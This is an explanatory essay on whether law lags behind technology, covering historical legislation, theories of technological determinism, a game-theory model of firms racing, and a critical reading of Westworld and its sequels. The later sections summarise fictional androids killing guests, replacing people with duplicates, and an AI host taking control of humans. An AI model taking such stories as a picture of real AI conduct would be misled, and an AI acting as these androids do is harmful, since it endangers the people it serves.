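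The Locomotive Act of 1865 was meant for heavy steam engines on ordinary roads, which frightened horses and damaged the surface, so requiring a man to walk in front of them made some sense. Kyprianou says that stagecoach and railway companies lobbied for the act because they feared that cars would replace them, and that it severely damaged the early car industry. But nobody was selling cars in 1865, and Karl Benz didn't patent his in Germany until 1886. Legislation like this does sometimes protect established businesses. The legal scholar Dickinson finds a recurring pattern in which a new technology inspires wonder, then fear, then laws that entrench existing companies.

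The act was therefore a rule for one machine, written in words broad enough to cover another, and it stayed in force for ten years after the second machine appeared. It doesn't show that legislators foresaw the second machine and suppressed it. This was also a legal lag, though the law was too strict, as with the Delaney Clause.

The damage the act did is harder to measure. French and German manufacturers were several years ahead of British ones by 1896, and a 4 mph limit can't have helped British inventors test their designs or find buyers. But the United States had no such national law, and Americans got their first cars only in about 1895. The act probably delayed Britain by a few years at most. Parliament could also reverse it simply by passing another act, whereas undoing a century of building around the car would have been much harder.

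### The same technology in different countries

Almost all of the evidence so far comes from studies of single countries, which makes it hard to separate the effects of a technology from the effects of local politics. In *Does Technology Drive Law?*, Jones (2017) compares several countries instead. She sets out to disprove "technological exceptionalism", the theory that some technologies are so new that they force systematic changes in the law. She argues that if the theory were right, the same sequence should occur in every country the technology reaches: people adopt it, it strains society, the old law falls short, and lawmakers change the law.

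The camera is a weaker example of law falling behind technology than it is supposed to be. George Eastman put the Kodak on sale in 1888, and two years later the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained about "instantaneous photography" in a famous article calling for a right to privacy. But the Kodak cost $25, and developing its hundred pictures cost another $10. The $1 Brownie, which Eastman's company advertised to children, came out in 1900, ten years after the article. Warren and Brandeis were also worried about gossip in newspapers.

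French law had already dealt with a similar problem in 1867, when the novelist Alexandre Dumas sued a photographer for distributing embarrassing pictures of him with his mistress. Dumas admitted that he had sold the rights, but the court held that a person could withdraw consent to protect his dignity. It drew on ideas about private life from an 1819 debate over press freedom. For most of the twentieth century, British courts asked whether somebody had broken a duty of confidence, and it made little difference whether a camera was involved. Contrary to the pacing account, the spread of cheap cameras did not push all three countries towards new law at about the same time.

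Jones somewhat overstates how early the Americans were. By her own account, amateurs eagerly took up the $25 Kodak, so Warren and Brandeis could see the trouble as well as predict it. Their article also wasn't law, and New York's highest court refused to recognize a right to privacy in 1902. The state legislature created a limited one the following year.

Computers fit the theory even less well. The German state of Hesse passed the earliest data protection law in 1970, although the United States had the leading computer industry and, on that theory, its law should have come under strain first. Sweden followed in 1973 with a national law that required a government board's permission to put personal records into machine-readable form. West Germany passed a federal law in 1977. In 1978 France gave people a right not to have a computer alone make decisions that affected them legally.

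An American government committee considered the same machines in 1973 and recommended broad legislation. Congress responded with the Privacy Act of 1974, which covered only federal agencies. Congress had already passed a law on credit reports, but it set no general rules for how companies could use personal data, and none existed when Jones wrote in 2017. She attributes the difference from Europe to history and politics. Many Europeans remembered what governments had done with personal records earlier in the century, while American officials hoped computers would cut waste and errors in welfare payments.

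Whether American privacy law lagged behind technology depends on what one thinks the law should have said. People who want a general privacy law will count more than forty years of delay, while those who prefer separate rules for credit, health and government records will say that Congress considered the matter and made its choice in 1974. The same difficulty arises with printing. Centuries passed between Gutenberg's press and the first copyright laws, but that was a lag only if fifteenth-century authors should have had copyright.

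American regulators were late to write rules for drones, and the technology had to wait for them. The Federal Aviation Administration in effect banned commercial drones until its rules were ready, and three states declared their own moratoriums. Manufacturers complained that the country was giving away its lead. A spokesperson for the Washington Nationals baseball team said it had used drones for promotional material without permission. In Britain, meanwhile, the privacy regulator added drones to its code for security cameras. Germany already required consent to publish a picture of somebody, including one taken by a drone.

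The comparison is imperfect because the FAA was worried about collisions, while the British code was about privacy. European countries also limited where drones could fly and who could fly them. Still, the comparison shows that a country with a general rule about pictures has less to do when a new kind of camera appears. The American delay also shows that slow regulators don't always leave a technology uncontrolled. Delay protects the public and frustrates the inventor if nobody may use the technology without permission, but it leaves the public unprotected and the inventor free to proceed if anyone may use it by default.

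The clearest of her cases is a mouse that researchers had genetically engineered to develop cancer, which became the first animal patented in the United States. Canada's patent law used almost the same words as American law, but Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that nobody could patent a higher animal. Since the technology was the same and the wording nearly so, the remaining explanation for the different outcomes is the judges and their legal culture.

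Jones concludes that no technology has ever been exceptional in this sense. Five or six cases, which she chose because people often call them exceptional, can't establish such a sweeping claim, but they do make it hard to believe that a technology determines what the law will be. They don't refute the pacing problem, which is a more modest claim, because lawmakers in every country might still be late, by different amounts and with different laws. Jones adds that the length of the delay varies a great deal with politics and a country's existing rules, so a long delay in one place is poor evidence of what the technology itself made unavoidable.

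### Does it matter if law is late?

*Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter?* (Aspray and Doty, 2023) gives twelve arguments that technology outpaces policy and seven criticisms of that view, with information technology and American policy as its main examples. The twelve arguments point to weaknesses in policymaking. This fits the earlier evidence that Marchant's case depends more on slow institutions than on accelerating invention, and it means that better institutions could in principle solve much of the problem.

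Hurst described the law's most serious weakness in the history above. Legislators and judges deal with problems one at a time, but a technology can remake a society through thousands of small changes that never come before any of them together. He also thought they had particular trouble with scientific and technical matters, which amateurs find hard to judge. But the variety Jones found among governments is the best evidence that technology does not by itself make law late. Hesse, for example, passed a computer law before most people had used a computer.

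Delay also matters more when a harm grows quickly. The institutions Khan describes usually adapted within decades, which may be tolerable for a slow-growing harm but is much less reassuring for a product that spreads quickly. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a product injures 1,000 people a year and an effective law takes twenty years. There would be 20,000 injuries before the law took effect. If the annual number instead doubled every two years, there would be about 2.5 million.

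Adjudication by analogy is also limited because it needs a series of disputes, each small enough for society to survive and for the next judge to learn from. Steamboat passengers lost luggage many times, and telegraph companies lost hundreds of messages, so courts had many chances to correct a bad rule. They would not have those chances if the first accident did most of the damage.

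## Does technology drive itself, or do people drive it?

Judges and legislators made choices about steamboats, cars and cameras, and those choices differed between countries. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, thought such choices made little difference in the long run. His book *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964, is the classic argument for technological determinism, the view that critics attributed to Ogburn.

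### Ellul's argument

Ellul's subject was "technique", which includes far more than machines. P2P Foundation's *Technological Society* quotes his definition, "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. Filing systems and advertising campaigns are both techniques in this sense.

Ellul thought that efficiency left people with nothing to choose. Suppose an engineer tests two pumps and finds that one moves twice as much water with the same fuel. On Ellul's account, that result already determines which pump will be used. A company that keeps the worse pump will lose customers to a competitor with the better one, and an army with worse methods will lose battles. The more efficient technique is therefore adopted everywhere, even if nobody likes it.

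The pump example is persuasive because nearly everybody wants the same thing from a pump. But efficiency means getting more of one thing for less of another, and people have to decide which things to count. Leaded petrol was efficient for General Motors' shareholders but not for children who lived beside busy roads.

Ellul also argued that techniques multiply almost by themselves. A new technique can combine with existing ones, so the more there are, the faster others appear. Ten techniques can form 45 different pairs, and twenty can form 190. New techniques also cause problems that only further techniques can solve. In Ellul's example, kitchen disposal units made housework easier by sending garbage down the sink. This polluted the rivers, so engineers had to find ways to put oxygen back into the water. He wrote that techniques would still need people, but that "literally anyone can do the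 job, provided he is trained to it".

But most combinations are useless, and somebody has to pay for the search for good ones. Bloom and colleagues' evidence that ideas are getting harder to find suggests that people have to keep this search going. Not every city accepted garbage disposal units, either. New York City banned them in most areas for years to protect its sewers and waterways, and lifted the ban only in 1997.

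Ellul's theory allows for cases like this. He accepted that any particular technique can run into barriers and claimed only that technique as a whole has no limit, which makes his theory hard to test. A post on the Understanding Society blog, *technological inevitability* (2008), rejects determinism because some technologies never fully developed, such as the water mill in the ancient world and the Betamax video recorder. Betamax is a poor counterexample, since people bought VHS recorders instead and home video arrived anyway. The water mill is a better one, although archaeologists have found more Roman mills than historians used to expect. To refute Ellul on his own terms, a critic would need to find a civilization that stopped improving its techniques without collapsing.

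The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* argues that it is unjust to call Ellul a doomsayer, because his other writings offer freedom and hope. That is a fair point about Ellul, but the argument of *The Technological Society* is still bleak.

### Drifting into arrangements nobody chose

In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) takes Ellul seriously without accepting his whole theory. He complains that critics often refute things Ellul never said. Ellul knew, for example, that governments decide which research to pay for. But Winner thinks Ellul was wrong to treat science and technique as the same thing and to ignore the difference between making a discovery and using it. He also asks whether Ellul assumed his conclusion that individuals are unimportant, since Ellul chose to study society at a level where individual actions are invisible.

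Ellul's best evidence was that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, whom Winner quotes, thought it made little difference to society whether Alexander Graham Bell or Elisha Gray produced the telephone in 1876, since somebody was going to. This shows that individual inventors matter less than their biographers claim, but not that technology drives itself. Telegraph companies badly wanted a way to send several messages along one wire, and Bell and Gray had both been working on that problem, so it isn't a great coincidence that both arrived at the telephone.

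In Winner's restatement of Ellul's argument, technique will grow rapidly if people everywhere are willing to seek and use new techniques, if organized groups are working on them, and if there are existing techniques to build on. This is much more plausible than the idea that technique is a force with a life of its own. But the first two conditions depend on what people want and how they organize themselves, and those can change.

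Winner's main example of how a society can lose control comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips. Herders soon began using snowmobiles instead of skis and sleds, because the machines let them do the annual roundup in a single operation. They no longer needed to stay close to the animals all winter, so tame reindeer went wild, and people could then catch them only with snowmobiles. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases put too much strain on pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines, so they sold their animals and gave up herding, and a highly egalitarian society very quickly became unequal.

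The herders chose the snowmobile for good reasons, but nobody intended to cause unemployment or make the reindeer wild. Winner calls this "technological drift," in which many people make sensible decisions for narrow reasons and together produce a result that none of them chose. The machines had no purpose of their own, and no part of the outcome was inevitable in 1960.

Drift is a particular problem for democracies. In the usual American theory of politics, people who share an interest organize and bargain with other groups. But people can't organize against a harm they don't yet know about, and once they find out, they may only be able to ask for compensation. Winner wrote that Americans had been watching television for almost thirty years before researchers seriously asked what it was doing to children.

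Winner doesn't accept ignorance as a full excuse. Anyone could have predicted that cities would get noisier, for example, and somebody could have limited the noise before it damaged people's health. He thinks people in modern societies tolerate drift because they expect most of the surprises to be pleasant. If they demanded to know every consequence in advance, they would miss many useful inventions, so they agree not to ask too early. He calls this "voluntary determinism". The term seems to describe a common attitude well, but it is very different from Ellul's claim that people have no part in the matter, because people who have agreed not to ask can change their minds.

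### Hughes and technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes placed himself between people who think technology shapes society and people who think society shapes technology. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, defines technological determinism as the belief that technology is "the ultimate cause of social change". Ellul's view included this belief, but he also held that technology develops by its own logic. A person can accept either claim without the other. For example, the snowmobile transformed Skolt society, but a Canadian company designed it to make money, so it did not develop by its own logic.

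In Hughes's history of the gyrocompass, as in Ellul's examples, a new technique solved a problem that earlier ones had caused, but an arms race paid for the research. Nineteenth-century shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, and the magnetism from both disturbed the ships' compasses. Naval guns were also firing over longer distances, so a small error in direction mattered more. By the First World War, several inventors, including the American Elmer Sperry, had built a compass that relied on the earth's rotation instead of magnetism. Sperry found that established manufacturers rarely wanted to abandon products in which they had invested, so he often had to set up new companies as well as invent new devices.

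In *Networks of Power* (1983), Hughes compared how electricity supply grew in different places. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarizes his conclusion that the outcome depended on "social pulls and constraints" as well as on what the science allowed. London, where local authorities were strong, had dozens of small electricity companies using different voltages, while a single company came to dominate Chicago. According to American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes disagrees when people call technology a juggernaut, because nervous small-town councils in Victorian England stopped electrification for many years. The councils only delayed it, so this is better evidence that people can control when and how a technology arrives than that they can keep it out.

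Hughes argued that a system acquires "technological momentum" as it grows. It comes to include companies, trained workers and expensive plants, and the people involved have strong reasons to keep it going in the same direction. Like any entrenched technology, a system with momentum is hard to change, but it also has people looking for ways to make it bigger.

Hughes introduced the idea in a 1969 article about the German chemical industry. Before and during the First World War, the company BASF built huge plants to make ammonia at high pressure, and the army needed it for explosives. After the war the company still had the plants and the engineers, so it looked for other things to make in the same way. It made methanol, and then its successor, IG Farben, made petrol from coal. The petrol cost far more than imported fuel, and in 1933 IG Farben agreed to produce it for the new Nazi government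 in return for a guaranteed price. The managers could have closed the plants instead, but that would have meant writing off a great deal of money and ending many careers.

In *Momentum*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg also gives the example of American suburbs built around the car, which public transport can no longer easily serve. He adds that electricity companies kept building huge central power stations when solar power and other small generators were showing promise. Solar power has since spread quickly as it became cheap, so a better alternative can overcome momentum. Feenberg hoped that developing countries, particularly China, would learn from Western mistakes before they committed themselves. China has built an enormous network of railways and metros, but it has also become the world's largest market for cars.

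Momentum explains more than determinism does because it allows for both the councils and the suburbs, but nobody has a way to measure it. Historians can see afterwards that a system had become very hard to redirect, but the theory is little help in judging whether a new technology has already reached that point. Someone using it would know to look at things like how many jobs and buildings depend on the technology, but not how many are too many.

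### How two firms can lose control

Momentum takes time to build, but competition can make even a young technology seem out of control when everyone involved is choosing freely. Suppose two firms are developing the same product. Each can restrain itself and spend another year testing, or rush and start selling at once. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better for the firm.

| | Firm B restrains | Firm B rushes |
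|---|---|---|
| Firm A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Firm A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by restraining. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by restraining. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

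Each manager can honestly say that holding back alone would only hand the market to a rival. A journalist who interviewed both would find that they wanted to slow down and couldn't, and might conclude that the technology was driving itself. In this sense, the strong version of the autonomy claim, that development would continue even if the people involved wanted it to stop, can be true without any mysterious force. But it is true only of the firms acting separately, and someone who could change their payoffs could change the result.

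A promise of restraint isn't enough, because each firm still gains 1 by breaking it. A fine of more than 1 for rushing works, because rushing then leaves a firm worse off than restraint in both columns. If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the fine has to be more than 4.

The firms might also restrain themselves without a regulator if they expect to face the same choice many times and can see what the other did. Suppose each restrains itself until the other rushes, and then rushes forever. A firm that rushes first gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. If *d* is the chance that there will be another round each time, the expected loss is *d*/(1 − *d*), which equals or exceeds the gain when *d* is at least one-half. If rushing alone paid 10 instead of 4, the immediate gain would be 7, and *d* would have to be at least seven-eighths. Restraint is therefore least stable when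 people expect one winner to take the whole market, a fear that also appears in arguments about competition among AI developers.

Customers could also change the game by avoiding firms that sell untested products. If that cut the reward for rushing alone from 4 to 2.5, a firm would prefer to restrain itself if its rival did, but would still prefer to rush if its rival rushed. It would then be stable for both firms to restrain themselves or for both to rush, and the outcome would depend on what they believed about each other. With these numbers, a firm does better by restraining itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than two-thirds, so a believable promise of restraint could help.

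The table covers only the two firms. Their customers might be better off if both rushed, because they would get a useful product a year earlier, and competition law exists partly to stop firms from agreeing to hold back. The example shows how firms can be trapped into rushing, but whether anyone should intervene depends on how dangerous the product is. Intervening also requires someone with the power to do it, which is a problem when the competitors are governments, because nobody can fine them.

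Real cases are rarely this simple. A Skolt herder who kept to his skis would soon have been unable to round up his animals, because other people's snowmobiles had made them wild. His problem resembled the firms', but both firms would prefer mutual restraint, whereas the herders who did well out of snowmobiles might not have wanted everyone to give them up. The economist Robert Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) allows for both kinds of case. It treats determinism as a problem of one period of history, in which "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". On this view, technology seems to drive itself where institutions are weak, and may stop doing so if people build stronger ones.

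### Who benefits from the story that law can't keep up?

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science, technology and law, argues that if people control technology, the belief that nobody does may protect those who have most of the control. In *The Ethics of Invention* (2016), she writes that technology "rules us as much as laws do", so decisions about it are political even when engineers make them. She objects to the story in which technology races ahead and law trails behind. That story makes weak governance seem natural, when legislators may have chosen it or lobbyists may have paid for it. It also leaves developers in charge, because somebody has to decide how a product works while everyone else waits for the law.

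According to a review quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Book Review* (2016), Jasanoff thinks ethical deliberation "has lagged behind" innovation. This is consistent with her rejecting the usual explanation for the lag, that technology drives itself. ASEE Prism's *Innovation’s Dark Side* (2016) quotes her as saying that technology is "neither self-propelling nor value free". In an interview, Mother Jones' *Technological Innovation Doesn’t Have to Make Us Less Human*, she compares responsibility for technology with the responsibility that voters at least try to take for the people they elect.

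The history of genetic engineering gives her criticism some support. In 1975, the biologists who had paused their experiments on combining DNA met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for resuming them. Many scientists remember this as a model of responsible self-regulation, but Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut (2015) argue in *CRISPR Democracy* that the scientists kept ethics and biosecurity off the agenda. They concentrated on preventing accidental escapes from laboratories and did not consider what would happen when companies deliberately planted modified crops. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Their self-regulation helped persuade Congress not to legislate, and the questions they had left out came up again later in long fights over modified food.

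Some of what followed happened because officials didn't apply rules already in place, not because lawmaking was slow. When American officials approved modified crops, activists had to sue to make them follow existing laws, such as the requirement for an environmental impact statement. By 2015, the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, had never used its power to step in when the owner of a patent on research it had funded priced patients out of a treatment.

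Jasanoff and her colleagues have the advantage of hindsight. The scientists at Asilomar left out the release of modified organisms partly because they felt unable to assess the risks reliably. Jasanoff's group wants a much wider public to discuss gene editing for as long as it takes to agree on new norms, but this would leave developers in charge for longer unless somebody restricts the technology in the meantime. Germany's approach to the genetic testing of embryos is more encouraging. In 2011, eleven members of its national Ethics Council wanted to prohibit the procedure altogether, but thirteen wanted to allow it only under strict conditions, and parliament followed the majority.

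In *Runaway Technology* (2021), Joshua Fairfield, a law professor at Washington and Lee University, calls the idea that law can't keep up "propaganda advanced by technology companies eager to avoid legal responsibility". He thinks the problem is largely American, since many other countries regulate new technologies when they decide to. He says lawyers are often ahead of a technology but wait years for it to mature because they are afraid of making rules too early.

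Fairfield argues that law is a social technology that people build out of language so they can cooperate. When people invented spears, they also needed rules about when it was acceptable to kill someone with one. Money, companies and nations are inventions of the same kind, which exist because enough people agree to behave as if they do. If people can invent new machines, he reasons, they can invent new rules to go with them. He wants lawyers to think of law as a method of adapting to change, and to pay less attention to the current rules.

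The comparison is useful because it treats a late law as something people failed to make, but it leaves out the important difference that an inventor can build a machine without asking anybody who dislikes it. A law usually needs the support of a majority, and some of the people who have to agree may lose money by it. American workers waited decades for compensation laws after Germany adopted them. In a similar example, Fairfield says that law does not seriously constrain governments from spying on their citizens, even where the citizens broadly agree that it should. He makes a good case that law can keep up with technology, but gives less evidence about whether it will.

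His charge of propaganda also doesn't settle whether the claim is true. A company that sells flood insurance benefits when people believe floods are getting worse, but floods may still be getting worse. The company's interest is a good reason to check its figures against someone else's. Some of the evidence that regulation lags behind technology comes from people with nothing obvious to gain, such as the steamboat passengers who waited more than forty years for proper boiler inspections.

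Companies are not the only ones who find it useful to claim that technology has outpaced the law. Fairfield mentions James Comey, who as director of the FBI told Congress in 2015 that encrypted phones were leaving the police unable to stop crimes. Comey wanted the government to have more power over technology companies, which wanted it to have less, but both could make the same claim. Academics who study the gap and agencies that want larger budgets also stand to gain from it. Because so many people benefit from the claim, knowing who benefits doesn't help much in judging whether it is right.

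In addition to the claim that law is late, companies that want to avoid regulation need people to believe that it must always be late, or that there is no point in trying. Jones's comparison of early privacy laws shows differences between countries that are good evidence against this, but a mistaken belief can still have effects. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". A legislator convinced that any law will arrive too late has little reason to start writing one, and that delays the law.

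## What do the Westworld androids say about runaway innovation?

Films about machines that get out of control have reached far more people than Ellul's and Winner's writing. One of the best known is *Westworld* (1973), which the novelist Michael Crichton wrote and directed. In the film, androids, robots that look human, begin to kill the guests at a holiday resort.

FictionMachine's *Have We Got a Vacation for You* (2017) quotes Crichton's complaint that everyone remembers the killer robot, although the film also has a scene in which the staff discuss closing the resort. He thought the film was "as much about that decision as anything".

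### How the resort fails

The resort, Delos, charges guests $1,000 a day to live in ancient Rome, medieval Europe or the American West. Guests can have sex with the androids or kill them, and technicians repair the damage overnight. The guns have heat sensors that stop them from firing at humans. A team of supervisors runs everything from an underground control room. The main characters are two visitors, Peter Martin and John Blane. Peter twice shoots an android known as the Gunslinger, played by Yul Brynner.

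Breakdowns become more frequent in Roman World and Medieval World, then appear in Westworld too. The chief supervisor thinks they are spreading like an infectious disease. When a colleague scoffs, he replies that these machines are almost as complicated as living organisms, that other computers designed some of them, and that "we don't know exactly how they work."

As the faults spread, the supervisors discuss closing the resort. They believe the guests already there are safe, and they worry that a total shutdown would damage tourists' confidence. They compromise by turning away new visitors and letting the current guests stay.

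A robotic rattlesnake bites John. In Medieval World, a serving maid rejects a guest's advances, and a black knight later kills him in a sword fight. The supervisors cut the power to stop the androids, but the androids have reserve power, and the supervisors suffocate, trapped in the airtight control room. The Gunslinger shoots John dead and hunts Peter through the resort until Peter destroys it with acid and fire.

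The deaths in the control room resemble what Charles Perrow called a normal accident. Cutting the power is sensible in an emergency, and there are good reasons to give a robot reserve power. Together, these disabled the operators and left the machines running. Unlike the people in a normal accident, though, the supervisors were to blame, because they had kept paying guests among machines they knew were faulty.

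### What the critics think went wrong

In *We Don't Know Exactly How They Work*, Bigliardi (2019) reviews about twenty critics who have written about the film and its successors, and finds that each explains only part of the story.

Many people think the film is about a revolt. *Behind the Scenes on Westworld* (Lightman, 1973) introduces an interview with Crichton by describing a Gunslinger that "no longer is willing to be a target" and that becomes more human as it gets closer to killing. The Italian critic Antonio Fabozzi also saw a rebellion, in which the androids stood for exploited workers. Brynner's performance encourages this reading, since his Gunslinger seems to bear a grudge as it pursues the man who shot it.

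The rest of the film offers much less support for a revolt. Faults spread through the whole resort, even to a mechanical snake, which is unlikely to feel resentment. No android makes a demand or explains itself. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Westworld* classes the film as horror rather than science fiction, and its companion entry on the television series argues that nobody could plausibly turn these robots into slaves trying to free themselves. The critic Despina Kakoudaki probably best explains the disagreement. She suggests that the killings may be only a malfunction, but that they affect an audience in the same way as a revolt.

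Other critics blame commerce. In 1975, Gerald Mead and Sam Appelbaum thought the film's stated moral was about companies that exploit people's fantasies and about dependence on technology. More recently, Larry Busk pointed out that guests always play cowboys and nobles, never miners or serfs, and that the resort hides the work that keeps the illusion going. Bigliardi replies that the film shows no owner, board or meeting about money. The colleagues who overrule the chief supervisor seem to doubt his theory more than they care about profit. This is a fair reply, though he admits that Crichton may not have been able to afford more actors. But the supervisors do raise a commercial worry, the confidence of tourists, at the moment when closing the resort would have saved everyone.

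Kevin LaGrandeur blames the killings on irresponsible oversight, because Delos put the androids into service without checking them thoroughly for flaws or giving them adequate failsafe devices. The plot fits this reading closely. The heat sensors protected guests from guns, but the film never explains what protected them from blades, and the first guest to die is killed with a sword. Bigliardi counts this among the film's logical holes, but it could equally well be a gap in Delos's safety planning. A scene that appears only in the original script also supports LaGrandeur's reading. Two technicians realize what is happening before the supervisors do, and one complains that the supervisors just walk around giving orders.

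Bigliardi's own explanation is that we overestimate what we know. The Greeks used "hubris" for a pride that offended the gods. Bigliardi keeps only the gap between how much people think they understand and how much they do. He writes that people can make this mistake without feeling like geniuses. They only have to think they understand a thing well enough to control it when they don't. A technician in the film makes this mistake when he interrupts his escape to tell Peter how well built the Gunslinger is, and it kills him. Bigliardi does not conclude that people should give up on technology. He even thinks the androids were worth building, provided their makers treated their own understanding as provisional.

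This explains why the supervisors felt able to keep the resort open, which LaGrandeur takes for granted. But Bigliardi applies it too broadly. He attributes the same error to the engineers, the tourists, the androids and even the critics, so it can't explain why some people wanted to close the resort and others didn't. He also writes that no one in these stories understands how little they understand. The chief supervisor, who understood the problem but was outvoted, is a clear exception, since Bigliardi's title quotes him admitting his ignorance.

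LaGrandeur's reading fits the most scenes, and Bigliardi's describes the supervisors' state of mind well. Neither critic asks who could have closed the resort against the wishes of the people running it.

### A resort without a regulator

In the film, operators lose control of their machines, and no public regulator appears. No inspector visits Delos, and nobody mentions a license or a safety law. The only law officer is the sheriff of Westworld, who jails Peter for shooting the Gunslinger and, in the script, tells him, "There's a law here now." But the sheriff is an android and part of the entertainment, and John frees Peter with explosives.

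*Westworld* can't illustrate the pacing problem, because nobody in it tries to regulate the technology and falls behind. It also isn't clear that governing Delos would have required new law. A court could have applied ordinary negligence law to a company that knew its machines were failing and kept its guests there, but the film doesn't show any legal action. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction criticizes the film for hardly suggesting that Delos is guilty of more than false advertising.

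The film illustrates autonomy on the same small scale as the Indian blackout: nobody controls the androids in the last part of the story. It is a weaker example of irreversibility, because until the first death, Delos could have closed with only some refunds and bad publicity. In the terms of the Collingridge dilemma, people learned of the fault while it was still easy to act, but they failed to do so.

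The supervisors had some excuse, because a pattern of breakdowns was not proof of danger. This is a small version of the evidence dilemma. The colleagues who doubted the disease theory could reasonably have asked for better evidence, but what was most likely to convince them was a guest's death. A rule written in advance, such as a promise by Delos to close whenever breakdowns passed a certain rate, might have helped because the supervisors wouldn't have had to agree on the cause.

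### What the sequels changed

*Futureworld* (1976), made without Crichton, opens two years after the disaster. Delos has spent $1.5 billion on safety and wants good publicity. Its scientific director explains that the controllers' human flaws helped cause the disaster, so robots now run the control room. This is a strange conclusion, because the only useful warning came from a human controller.

*Futureworld* also introduces outside scrutiny when Delos invites two journalists to review the resort. They discover that the company drugs its important guests, copies them and plans to replace them with duplicates who will protect its interests. The targets include a Russian general, a Japanese politician and the journalists themselves. The plan is a literal form of the "corporate capture" that Wallach complained of. The Delos representative who defends it, and who turns out to be a robot, says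 that humans, if left alone, will destroy much of the planet before the end of the decade.

The television series *Beyond Westworld* (1980) blames the original disaster on one scientist, Simon Quaid, who manipulated the androids and now wants to use them to take over the world. Delos is now the hero and employs androids in dangerous jobs. CBS cancelled the series after three episodes.

Both sequels replace the original's accident with a villain's plot. This gives the heroes someone to defeat, but the original teaches more about technology because nobody in it means any harm. The lesson of *Beyond Westworld* is to keep bad people away from androids, which would not have protected the guests in the original.

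In the HBO series *Westworld* (2016 to 2022), the androids, called hosts, are programmed not to harm guests, and staff wipe their memories after each story they act out. Delos, the park's owner, maintains that a machine can't feel pain, so nothing guests do to a host counts as harm. But one of the hosts' creators has added code that lets them become conscious over several decades, and some begin to remember what guests have done to them. A host named Maeve goes looking for the child she remembers as her daughter, and another, Dolores, shoots the park's surviving founder and leads a massacre of the guests.

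The television series raises the question of whether the androids should be controlled at all, which the 1973 film does not. If the hosts are conscious, a failsafe that keeps them obedient also keeps them captive. A regulator concerned only with the guests' safety would approve of wiping the hosts' memories. The revolt reading fits the film badly but fits the series very well, because Dolores and Maeve can give reasons for what they do. In the series, a designer who deliberately gave the hosts a way to wake up is also partly responsible for their escape, so it is not simply a loss of control.

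The third season moves from the park to the cities outside, where Rehoboam, an AI system built by a company called Incite, directs people's lives. Most people don't know how much of their future it decides, and they riot when Dolores reveals this. Rehoboam is almost the opposite of runaway innovation, since its purpose is to keep society from getting out of control. But a private company is steering society, and nobody has agreed to it. This is close to Jasanoff's view that technology rules people as much as laws do. In the fourth season, a host takes over and controls humans much as Delos once controlled hosts.

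Jonathan Nolan, who created the series with Lisa Joy, said in an interview excerpted on Crichton's website that questions that had seemed exotic in the film were becoming "frighteningly relevant". But the show's average viewership fell from 1.8 million in the first season to 0.8 million in the third and 0.3 million in the fourth.

### From Frankenstein to Jurassic Park

Robohub describes the 1973 film as "a very traditional Frankenstein narrative", though the comparison suits the series better. In Mary Shelley's novel (1818), Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature and abandons it. The creature learns to speak, asks for a companion, and commits murder after people reject it. Like the hosts in the series, it has a complaint that a reader can take seriously. The film's Gunslinger has no complaint it can express, and it comes from an organization with a control room and a repair department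 rather than from one man working in secret.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, introduced the word "robot". In the play, a company sells artificial workers to every country until the workers rise up and kill almost everyone. Near the end, the company's business manager says that its directors never really controlled how many robots it made, because the whole world wanted them. This is a much more direct statement of the autonomy claim than anything in *Westworld*, where a handful of people in one room make the decision.

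Crichton reused the idea of a failing theme park in his novel *Jurassic Park* (1990), with cloned dinosaurs in place of androids. In the 1993 film of the book, the mathematician Ian Malcolm remarks that when the Pirates of the Caribbean ride breaks down, "the pirates don't eat the tourists". Inverse notes that this is more or less what happens in *Westworld*. Like the chief supervisor in *Westworld*, Malcolm warns that nobody understands the system well enough to control it. *Jurassic Park* adds an enthusiastic owner and investors who, with their money at risk, insist that outside experts inspect the park before it opens.

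Crichton did not consider himself an enemy of technology. He told Lightman that the idea for *Westworld* came from seeing astronauts train to be as predictable as machines, and from a mechanical Abraham Lincoln at Disneyland. On his website, he called zip codes a concession to machines and said people would inevitably adapt to the machines they need. That is a mild form of technological determinism, but he didn't sound alarmed by it.

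Meyerson Strategy's *Westworld, Jurassic Park creator Michael Crichton’s 1993 plea to science* (2016) reports a talk in which Crichton said that beneficial technology often isn't very interesting in fiction. If the androids in *Westworld* had worked perfectly, he would have had no plot. The large number of stories about technology out of control is therefore very weak evidence about how often technology actually gets out of control.

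### Do these stories change what people think?

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) sorts the ideas in 300 works of fiction and nonfiction into four hopes and four matching fears. The hope that AI will give people power over others, for example, comes with the fear that AI will turn against them in an "uprising". Cave and Dihal argue that such ideas can influence how people develop and regulate AI even when the ideas have little to do with the real technology. That is plausible, but a catalogue of stories can't show how they affect an audience. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, 2024) notes that researchers still know relatively little about whether stories about AI influence public perceptions.

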